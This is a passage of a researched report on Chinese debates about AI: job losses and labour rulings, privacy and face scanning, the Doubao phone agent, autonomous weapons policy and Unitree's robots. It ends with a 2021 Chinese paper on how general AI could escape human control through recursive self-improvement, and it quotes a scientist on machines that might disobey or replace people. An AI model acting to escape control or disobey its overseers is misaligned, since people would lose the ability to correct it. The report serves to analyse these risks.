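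Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek had proposed far more detailed remedies. In March 2025, as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, he called for special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. He also wanted free training for low-income communities and a warning system that would require companies using a lot of AI to report the jobs it replaced. Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the state-run trade union federation, pointed to foreign models that would cost employers more, including a ban on replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in any one position and extra taxes of 0.5 to 3 per cent to fund unemployment benefits. Stephen G. describes both sets of proposals.

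### Rulings against dismissal, and the guidelines of October 2026

Labour arbitration produced the first measure with direct consequences for an employer. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a technology company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the circumstances on which it was based, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator rejected this argument because a material change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a new government policy, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000. The bureau added that employers in this position should first try to retrain the worker, transfer them or change their contract.

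Workers also won later cases. In July 2026 the state portal 中国网 reported in *公司以"AI替岗"为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) that a worker laid off because of "AI replacing the post" had won double compensation. The following month the Russian technology site iXBT reported that a court in Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, had found a dismissal after automation unlawful. Pak (2026) reported in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers were still anxious.

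They have some reason to. Employers can let short contracts expire, leave vacancies unfilled or hire through agencies, all without dismissing anyone. Stephen G. adds that many workers avoid arbitration because they fear a record of it will put off future employers. But a friend of Sheehan's told him that arbitration claims are common and often succeed. Sheehan suspects that the authorities mean the rulings to slow the transition and gain time, which seems a more realistic aim than stopping it.

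National policy took longer. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment, and on 23 October the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, from creating AI-related occupations to early warning of job losses, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Officials are to introduce AI first in dangerous work and sectors short of labour, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The government was thus willing to slow AI adoption in some workplaces to protect jobs.

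The monitoring system resembles the one Liu had asked for, though that does not prove he inspired it. His grace period appears only in a weak form, with companies encouraged to give affected staff advance notice when they introduce AI on a large scale. Neither account includes his special insurance.

The guidelines also conflict with the AI+ plan, which aims to bring AI devices, agents and applications to more than 70 per cent penetration across society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could do the most harm if it succeeds, because faster adoption would also bring disruption sooner. Money may also be short. When China closed coal mines between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced workers and expected local governments to add similar sums. Many local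 governments, which must carry out much of the new policy, are now deep in debt.

### Social stability or inequality?

Much of what Chinese officials say about job loss treats it as a matter of social stability, though it would be too simple to say that only the West treats it as a matter of income and inequality. Sheehan finds that the Party worries about both unemployment and public anxiety about it. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, ran an article under a headline declaring that "technological anxiety must also be controllable", which told online platforms to stop frightening people about being left behind. When People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, described a "safety net" for workers, it listed education schemes, none of which would give workers money.

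But Chinese sources also discuss distribution. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warned that capital, technology and data were gaining importance while "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished". A year earlier, version 1.0 had said only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". The October guidelines include a task on income distribution. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, recently discussed the "Engels' pause", the decades in early industrial Britain when output rose but wages barely grew. He recommended sharing the gains from technology.

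Concern about stability is not purely Chinese either. In a book written in English, whose headline figure was about American jobs, Kai-Fu Lee warned of "tremendous social disorder and political collapse" caused by unemployment and "gaping inequality". He evidently thought inequality leads to disorder, so the inequality and stability framings describe the same danger at different stages. Some of the talk of stability also comes from Western analysts interpreting Beijing's motives, such as Singer, in Washington, who describes jobless science graduates as a threat to China's social stability.

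The proposed remedies differ more clearly. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that Silicon Valley usually proposes reducing working hours, retraining workers or redistributing wealth. In Shanghai, Ma proposed shorter hours and better education, and Chinese officials are enthusiastic about retraining. The leadership is more hesitant about redistribution. In a 2021 speech, Xi warned against "welfarism", which he said had produced lazy people living on unearned income in Latin America. Chinese authorities have so far preferred to make employers keep their workers. For those who lose their jobs anyway, the October guidelines call for training, help finding work and prompt payment of the unemployment insurance they are already entitled to.

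## Privacy: Robin Li's 2018 remark and the reaction to it

Company heads could describe job losses as some years away, but not privacy risks, because their own products were already collecting the data. On 26 March 2018 Robin Li told the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of officials and executives in Beijing, that Chinese people were "more open and less sensitive about the privacy issue" and that in many cases they would trade privacy for convenience, safety or efficiency. Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People ‘Less Sensitive’ About Privacy?* (2018) recorded the almost immediate anger at his remark. One user of the microblog Weibo called it "shameless and underhanded".

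### What Li said and left out

Li said Baidu would use personal data on the condition that it thought this would benefit the user and the user agreed, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese internet users criticize Baidu CEO*. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* summarised him as speaking "under the premise of privacy protection".

Translators disagree about whether Li was describing Chinese people or encouraging them to be more open. *Permission denied?*, published by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, quotes him as saying that they "can be even more open". Encouragement would fit the rest of the talk, in which he said that only 20 per cent of useful data was online, that companies held the other 80 per cent, and that pooling more of it would bring exponential gains.

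Li treated privacy as a possession that its owner may trade, and the loss that concerned him was unused data. Reports of his talk contain nothing about what happens to people who refuse the trade or whose data leak. He also counted safety among the things people get in return, and the police are largely responsible for safety in public places. Yang (2018), in *How much do Chinese people care about privacy?*, discussed the remark alongside the Communist Party's new surveillance projects, a connection Li does not seem to have made.

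Li had some defenders. Wang Weilin, a communications graduate in Beijing, told Sixth Tone that people who use Baidu Maps happily share their location, and that many hand over their contact details for a coupon. But a Mr Liu in Shanghai, quoted in ABC's *Why do the Chinese seem more willing to give up their privacy*, said that "we cannot use the app without sacrificing our privacy". Both men described people giving up personal data, but that behaviour alone doesn't show whether people are willing or have no choice. MIT Technology Review cited a survey in which 54 per cent of Chinese internet users considered breaches of personal data "severe". This is some evidence against Li's view, though people can resent leaks and still trade their data for a coupon.

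Baidu's own record is a better test of his condition. In December 2017 the Jiangsu Consumer Council, a government-backed body, sued the company over its search and browser apps. The council alleged that the apps could access users' calls, location, messages and contacts without telling them, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Sued Over Claim It Illegally Obtained Users’ Data* (2018). Baidu replied that the apps could not monitor phone calls and never would. Xinhua's *Consumer rights group withdraws complaint against Baidu* (2018) reported that the council dropped the case after Baidu removed the disputed functions. That report appeared 11 days before Li told the forum that Baidu asked its users first.

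The Beijing News argued that the agreements on phones and websites are so long and vague that many people click "I agree" without reading them, and that such a click should not bind anyone. China Daily carried the comment as *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018). If that argument is right, Li's condition that users agree protects them very little, since almost everyone who uses an app has "agreed" to its terms.

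### Lao Dongyan's case against face scans

The fullest Chinese argument against trading away privacy came from Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua. In October 2019 she read that the Beijing subway planned to use facial recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Her response, *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology* (2019), starts with the reassurances people would offer her.

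Some would tell Lao to be grateful for a fatherly government's protection. She answered that the people who run any large organisation have selfish desires and weaknesses, and that even honest ones may let data leak. To those who thought only wrongdoers need worry, she replied that the law's protection of privacy gives each person a space to govern for themselves, and that "without privacy there is no freedom". She thought people who considered themselves too unimportant to watch were gambling on their luck and on the data's controller being an angel. Others agreed with her but saw no use in objecting, and she told them that nobody can know whether objecting is useless before trying.

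Her first argument against the subway plan itself was about consent. Chinese law already required consent for a phone number or an address. A face identifies someone more surely than either, so she argued that it should have at least as much protection. A company would therefore need the passenger's explicit consent, and a government body would need explicit authority in law; citing "security" would not be enough.

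She then compared the plan with a fare rise. The subway had consulted the public and held a hearing before it changed ticket prices, but it held no hearing on facial recognition. She asked whether biometric data were worth less than a few yuan.

She also asked who had authorised a transport department to sort people, what criteria it would use, and how passengers could find out about a bad classification and challenge it. She remarked that even rubbish is sorted by published criteria. She had seen no evidence of the promised efficiency, and argued that efficiency would not be a sufficient reason anyway, since the quickest way to move a crowd through a station is to have no security check at all.

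Lao's comparison with the fare hearing is very hard to answer, because she asks only that the authorities apply their own procedure consistently. She is less convincing when she says that the checks presume everyone guilty, since searching every passenger's bag accuses nobody in particular. But sorting passengers by face does single people out, and her questions about criteria and appeals are strong objections to it.

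Lao did not think consent solved the problem in commerce either. She argued that companies tempt people with small discounts and tell them too little, so people who agree to a face scan are rarely properly informed. But she feared commercial misuse much less than government misuse. At a lecture she met a media worker who had deleted the face-recognition features of WeChat and the payment app Alipay on the spot, out of fear of companies rather than the police. Lao felt the opposite. She could lose some money if a company abused her data, but she and her family could lose their reputation, work, freedom or lives to an abusive public authority. She added that the government also controls any data a Chinese company controls.

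### Guo Bing and the safari park

Guo Bing, who teaches law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, sued Hangzhou Safari Park for breach of contract and violation of consumer rights. He had bought an annual pass to take his child there at weekends. On 17 October 2019 the park texted him that passholders would now have to enter by face scan. When he went to check, staff were scanning visitors with their phones. Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* describes the case as widely acknowledged to be the first Chinese lawsuit over facial recognition. Weibo posts about it drew more than 100 million views, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*.

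Guo wanted the court to strike down the rule that made scanning compulsory, to deter other venues from imposing similar rules. The first court only ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him just over 1,000 yuan (about $150). On 9 April 2021 the appeal court upheld the verdict and ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too.

Guo objected to the appeal court's finding that he and the park had never agreed to entry by face scan, since both he and the park said they had. The finding let the judges treat the case as one man's contract dispute. If they had found consent, they would have had to decide whether it was legitimate and necessary for a zoo to process faces at all. Guo called a verdict that ordered only that his own data be deleted "basically a waste of paper", and he suspected that the judges were avoiding a question with consequences for a great many businesses.

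### Principles and laws

Companies preferred to answer such worries in general terms. Tencent said in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Privacy is not one of these four principles, and users could not sue Tencent under any of them for mishandling their data. The Jiangsu council got more from Baidu by suing it than users could get from principles like these.

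The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats facial data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent for their use. It allows face scanners in public places where public security requires them, and forbids operators to use the images for anything else without consent. In 2025 the internet regulator and the police ministry added rules specifically on facial recognition. *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires anyone who processes facial data to have "a specific purpose and sufficient necessity" and to choose the method that affects people least. If another way of checking identity would work, a face scan cannot be the only option.

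That last rule is roughly what Guo had asked the Hangzhou judges for. Lao got less of what she wanted, since neither text requires a public hearing before a new system is installed, and both allow scanning for public security, the justification she trusted least.

### The phone that reads its own screen

In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with an AI agent built into its operating system. The agent, Doubao, carries out tasks such as ordering a meal. An agent can do this through an interface provided by an app's developer, who then decides what the agent may see. Doubao instead had a system permission that let it read whatever was on the screen and tap the buttons as if it were the phone's owner. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, compares the permission to a master key.

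For tasks that need planning, the phone sends pictures of the screen to ByteDance's cloud at each step. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the company does not store them there or train its models on them. Many users were not reassured, especially after a video spread that showed someone finding their bank balance visible on other devices logged into Doubao. Within days, WeChat, Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, and several banks had blocked the agent.

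At Tencent's annual staff meeting in January 2026, Pony Ma said that recording people's screens and uploading the recordings to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", and that Tencent firmly opposed it. He also defended WeChat's slower approach, in which users decide where and when AI switches on, and praised Alibaba for linking its own assistant to its own apps (Zheng, 2026, *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone*).

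Ma had an obvious commercial interest, because when an agent orders dinner, nobody sees the delivery app's advertisements and the app only fulfils the order. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". LatePost, a Chinese business publication, concluded in July 2026 that the dispute was mainly about power between companies, not users' privacy.

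In September, ByteDance began selling a second phone, with a protocol that let developers block the phone's AI agent from operating their apps. Developers had 30 days to opt out, after which ByteDance would treat silence as permission. A columnist in 虎嗅's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) paraphrased the offer as "if you don't lock the door, I'll come in". He also noted that ByteDance's cloud business had helped write a financial-industry standard that forbids agents to read banking apps without the bank's authorisation.

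By 14 October, 155 apps had refused to work with the Doubao phone assistant, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its own, according to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot's chatbot Kimi also refused. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, says social networks refused because of private messages, shopping apps because of payments, and games because of cheating. The AI companies' reason looks more like competition, since an agent that operates a rival's chatbot takes over its users.

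Two days before the list came out, the AI company StepFun had announced a phone whose agent doesn't read screens and uses only what developers open to it. The technology outlet 定焦One reported that nearly 100 companies signed up, including Alipay and the delivery firm Meituan, both of which had refused Doubao. So screen reading did matter to them. But Meituan opened only its errand service, not food delivery, and WeChat stayed out. Privacy and security explain part of the resistance to screen reading, and the wish to keep customers explains much of the resistance that remained without it.

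Chinese scholars have been more interested in how such agents affect consent. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua argues that people are, for convenience, giving a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps. This is the trade Li described, on a much larger scale. Wang Yuan, a scholar of data law, points out that an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can tell the user beforehand exactly what the data will be used for. Wang would like consent to adjust as the use changes, but admits that constant pop-up boxes would soon stop working. Li set his condition as if data had one owner, but an agent also reads the messages of the other person in a chat, who has agreed to nothing.

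On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on devices with built-in agents. It calls for risk assessments, tighter management of permissions, and developers to declare whether agents may use their apps, Xinhua reported. An official said the notice was meant to encourage innovation as well as protect users.

### Companies and the state

Pony Ma could attack ByteDance so strongly partly because criticizing companies over privacy is acceptable in China, and the authorities do it too. In 2021 the state broadcaster devoted much of its annual consumer-rights gala to shops that collected customers' facial data without consent, and prosecutors in Jiangmen took housing compounds to court over the same practice. However, Sixth Tone observed that the new restrictions rarely apply to the police and their surveillance networks. The 2021 law covers state bodies, but they don't need consent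 for what their legal duties require.

Company heads seldom discuss government access to the data their companies hold. If Lao is right that the government controls whatever companies control, then officials can access a chat log on Tencent's servers as easily as a screenshot on ByteDance's. The reports of Ma's speech do not mention this. In one survey of Chinese students, however, surveillance ranked first among worries about AI.

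Lao kept writing about the state after her widely discussed 2019 essay, but it became harder. In January 2022 she wrote on Weibo that the authorities were using the pandemic as a pretext to control people with technology. The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre on China. Censors removed another post that May, according to the human rights network FORUM-ASIA. Two days later she posted again, asking China's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the dangers of big-data surveillance and calling for laws to limit it.

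## Autonomous weapons: open letters, a robot maker's pledge and Kai-Fu Lee's essay

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each attack. Facial recognition, which Lao Dongyan opposed on the Beijing subway, could help such a weapon find a particular person. Since 2017 a few Chinese company founders and scientists have publicly opposed autonomous weapons, mostly by signing letters that foreigners organised. Chinese diplomats also want a ban, but on a much narrower class of weapons. The Chinese army has displayed armed robot dogs from a company that had pledged not to weaponise its products.

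### Three signatures

In August 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies wrote to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists two signatories from China: James Chow of UBTECH, which makes humanoid robots in Shenzhen, and Robert Li of Sankobot. Elon Musk and two founders of DeepMind signed, but nobody from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent did. A later list, in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), adds names, but none from China.

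The founders warned that autonomous weapons would let wars be fought on a larger scale and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", and that despots, terrorists and hackers could misuse them. They asked governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not mention a ban, though Fortune (2017) reported that the accompanying press release did. Chow was therefore asking governments to act, and made no promises about UBTECH's own robots.

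In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In the second letter, Walsh and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), AI researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning specialist at Nanjing University, was the only signatory from mainland China.

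The president gave that assurance within days, and the 56 researchers called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). KAIST denied ever intending to build such weapons, so it may not have given up much. By signing, Zhou committed himself to more than Chow did, since he agreed to withhold his own cooperation, but he was putting pressure on a foreign university.

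### Kai-Fu Lee and Fu Ying on escalation

Kai-Fu Lee made a much fuller argument in *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021), an essay The Atlantic published on the twentieth anniversary of the 11 September attacks. He asked what would happen if terrorists no longer needed anyone willing to die.

Lee thought an experienced hobbyist could spend less than $1,000 to build a drone that hunts down and kills one person, using parts and free software from the internet. He estimated that a swarm of 10,000 drones, which could destroy half a city, might cost as little as $10 million. That figure is the price of one drone multiplied by 10,000, and it seems to leave out the work of building, arming and launching them. Lee also wrote that such a drone had nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, but people appear to have flown the drones in that attack by remote control. The attack is therefore good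 evidence that flying bombs are cheap, but it doesn't show that autonomous ones are.

Lee was as worried that autonomous weapons would spare attackers' lives as that they would save money. Few people are willing to die for a cause, which limits how many suicide attacks a group can carry out, and autonomous weapons would remove that limit.

Autonomous weapons might also be hard to trace. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck in return. Lee argued that deterrence fails if the victim cannot tell who attacked, and that the attacker might not be a country. His argument is more convincing for a single assassination than for a large swarm, because whoever moved and launched 10,000 drones would probably leave evidence.

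Lee expected an arms race in which each country builds autonomous weapons because it is nearly certain that its rivals will. He also feared that machines could escalate a clash into a nuclear war by acting faster than people, without understanding the consequences. But he thought the weapons could also spare soldiers' lives, and that a responsible army could use them to avoid killing civilians.

Lee found problems with every remedy he considered and did not choose between them. If a person had to approve each killing, the weapons would lose much of the speed that makes them useful, and armies could easily evade the rule. He thought earlier bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons had worked, but the United States, Britain and Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Regulators would first have to define an autonomous weapon and find a way to check for violations.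 For the distant future, he wondered whether countries might agree to fight only with robots, or only in software.

Lee also did not mention China's position, although Chinese diplomats had announced one three years earlier. He runs an investment firm in Beijing, which may be why he avoided the subject.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded a centre for security studies at Tsinghua, addressed the American and Chinese governments more directly. In December 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed the Brookings Institution, published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* in the magazine Noema. Their institutions had held talks on AI and national security since 2019.

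Fu was worried about weapons that don't work as intended. Flaws in AI could make it hard for an attacker to limit a strike, so the other side might suffer more damage than the attacker intended and hit back harder. She therefore wanted Chinese and American experts to work out limits together, including targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack. Her argument holds even if everyone knows who fired, so it applies better than Lee's to a crisis between two large armies. Unofficial talks aren't binding, but they can help leaders reach agreement later. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

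### Unitree's pledge

In October 2022 Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells four-legged robots, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or support anyone else who did. Videos had been circulating of robot dogs with guns strapped to them, including some of the signatories' own models.

The full text, reprinted by Crowe (2022) in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, has two weaknesses. The companies promised to review customers' intended uses for the robots, but only "when possible". They also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. An army could cite that exception for weapons it already had, but it only weakly justifies a new kind of armed robot.

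Unitree already knew it had little control over its robots after selling them. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, Russian media had shown its Go1 model carrying a rocket launcher. The company responded that its products were for civilian use only and that it could not trace this one, which it blamed on resellers.

In May 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV showed robot dogs in a joint exercise between the Chinese and Cambodian armies. A picture in Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) shows a robot dog with a rifle leading an assault into a building. A Chinese soldier told CCTV that the robot dog could replace people "in reconnaissance and target strikes". Kharon, an American firm that investigates companies' links to security risks, identified the robots as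 Unitree's B1 model.

Kharon reported further examples from 2025. In April, the army released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which the logo of Unitree's Go2 is visible. In July, at a military training exercise in a Chongqing vocational college, one Unitree dog carried a rifle and another fired a rocket across an athletics field.

These robots may not have been autonomous weapons. The defence publisher Janes reported that the smaller of the two models in Cambodia could plan its own route, which is different from choosing whom to shoot. But the 2022 pledge also covered remotely operated robots, so the signatories had said they would not support a robot dog with a rifle, even one controlled by a person.

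Unitree denied supplying the Chinese army, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint (2024). In August 2025 the company said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises or its sales to universities with military links.

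The denial is plausible, because buyers can arm a robot themselves. The Reuters journalist Michael Martina (2026) reported that American marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in the autumn of 2023. They presumably did so without the company's help.

Unitree's promise to review its customers' plans looks much weaker. Kharon found that at least eight universities that had bought its robots hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. North University of China, which is known for weapons research, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen the documents, but it could have guessed that such a customer might use a robot for weapons research.

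Sun concludes that Unitree "isn't really lying". He argues that the Chinese state doesn't need a secret contract, because ordinary incentives lead successful companies towards supplying the military. Unitree received 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in tax breaks in the first nine months of 2025. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, is vice-chair of a national standards committee whose members include part of a large defence company. The tax breaks are weak evidence for Sun's argument, since many governments subsidise robotics. The university sales are better evidence, because civilian robots can reach weapons researchers through them.

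Martina found that Wang's 2016 master's thesis listed "defense" among the possible applications of his work. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, after an earlier listing that Kharon described as brief.

### What China would ban

On 13 April 2018, four years before Unitree signed its pledge, Chinese diplomats told a United Nations expert group in Geneva that China wanted a new agreement banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. They stressed that it should forbid only the use of these weapons. Armies could therefore still develop and stockpile them. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

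In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, asked the great powers to show restraint. He opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, to be banned, and "acceptable" ones, to be regulated. It defines unacceptable weapons by five characteristics.

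| Characteristic | China's definition | Example of a system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A large enough lethal charge, and the means to use it | An unarmed reconnaissance drone |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone whose operator confirms the target |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | A drone that obeys a recall signal |
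| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that hunts one particular person |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A missile whose software does not change in use |

China proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, act without human control, cannot be recalled, kill indiscriminately and learn as they operate. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five characteristics leaves out a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing. The ban would not cover the drone in Kai-Fu Lee's essay, which recognises a person's face and kills them. That drone is lethal, could act without human control and might be impossible to recall, but it targets a specific person and need not learn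 as it operates.

Few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop, kills indiscriminately and changes in ways its makers did not expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban using this definition would therefore require China to give up very little, which is largely why Mako calls the position comfortable.

The definition also leaves a gap between the two classes. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that attacks only tanks but can't be recalled would be neither acceptable nor banned. China also wants each country to choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so an army would mostly be checking its own weapons.

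Mako also writes that commanders must answer for unlawful attacks, but responsibility is harder to assign when a person was only supervising a largely autonomous weapon. China requires "appropriate" human involvement, which could mean supervising a weapon without approving each target. Mako adds that China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, though he finds other major powers similarly secretive.

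Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) instead proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because of algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. This ban would cover Lee's drone however accurate it was. In its paper, China asks experts to distinguish weapons against people from weapons against equipment, but its criteria for a ban do not include this distinction.

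There is a reasonable case for a narrow ban. The Chinese paper argues that autonomy in one part of an attack, such as observation, does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence. Its model is the treaty ban on blinding lasers. A narrow ban is also easier for governments to agree on. But a ban that leaves out most of the weapons involved would do little to prevent the cheap assassinations and rapid escalation that Lee described.

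### The talks of 2026

China has supported a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for urgent work towards such an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

Conditions seemed to improve on 4 September 2026, when the expert group in Geneva, after three years of talks, agreed on a common description of these weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. A machine-made transcript of the following week's meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the reactions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text, but wanted treaty negotiations to start from it. Russia saw no need for new prohibitions. In a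 short statement, China welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, but did not ask for a treaty.

That same month, Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Fu Ying has raised a similar concern.

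In November the treaty's members failed to open formal negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Decisions need consensus, so as long as those two countries object, Chinese diplomats can support a treaty in principle without having to negotiate one.

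### Why Chinese engineers have not protested

In the same spring as the KAIST boycott, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. They forced Google to change course publicly. It decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in February 2025.

There is no known case of Chinese engineers staging a similar protest against their own country's military work. Some may well support such work, as many American engineers do. Chinese programmers can organise, and in 2019 they ran a huge online campaign on GitHub, an American code-sharing website, against the "996" working week. But that campaign was a complaint about employers, whereas a protest against military work would also challenge the Party, which commands the army.

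In March 2025 China introduced new limits on what people can say or publish about the military. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about how the army used its robots, it could not legally disclose this. Nobody protested in 2018, before these limits existed, and the limits make protest less likely now.

Engineers also may not know where their work ends up. Google's employees could ask their employer to cancel a specific contract, but Unitree's designers have no obvious contract to oppose when a robot goes to a university laboratory and perhaps from there to an army unit.

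## The 2021 paper on the dangers of general AI, and other scientists' accounts of control

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how AGI could escape human control and what engineers might do about it. This is a different danger from the drones Kai-Fu Lee feared, which would still serve whoever launched them. Seven Chinese researchers, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, wrote the paper. "Security" in the title translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", and most of the paper is about safety. The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the work through a project on making AI secure and "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for relying less on foreign technology.

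Sheehan found little in the argument that was new to Western researchers, but he thought it mattered because of Gao's influence with the government. But Gao had lectured the Politburo three years before the paper appeared, so the paper is not evidence of what he told China's leaders.

### An earlier quarrel over strong AI

Huang had already disagreed in print with Zhou Zhihua, the Nanjing University specialist who joined the KAIST boycott, about whether anyone should try to build such machines. Early in 2018 Zhou published a two-page essay on strong AI in the China Computer Federation's magazine. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Zhou wrote that recent progress had come from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and that mainstream researchers neither aimed at AGI nor recommended working on it. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not remain satisfied with weak AI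 and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

*Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) records a later panel discussion in which Zhou Zhihua gave his reasons. He wanted tools that obey and help people, and saw no need for self-conscious machines that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings". He said that aircraft designers had taken inspiration from birds without making their machines fly the way birds do. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed, and called an AI with all of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary". The psychologist Fu Xiaolan objected that a machine living among people as their counterpart would have to recognise and respond to their emotions, which seemed to her to require self-consciousness. Zhou Zhihua replied that a program can display emotion without having any.

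Most of the doubters at Boao had thought dangerous machines were impossible. Zhou Zhihua took the danger more seriously, but argued that useful tools don't need the qualities that would make them dangerous. That may be too hopeful, because a machine has to plan, adapt and get around obstacles to run a whole project. A machine that does these things well is harder to keep to its instructions, whether or not it is conscious.

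The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang then ran, issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with leading universities and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The signatories encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence but, unlike Zhou Zhihua, did not ask anyone to stay away from AGI. The principles are voluntary. They are mainly evidence that, by 2019, China's largest technology companies were willing to endorse a statement that mentioned superintelligence as a possible risk.

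### From self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

Liu and colleagues begin with a machine that people design and can control well. The machine might then devise rules for its own development, possibly much more efficiently than its designers could. Each improvement would make it better at producing the next, until its understanding far exceeded its designers'.

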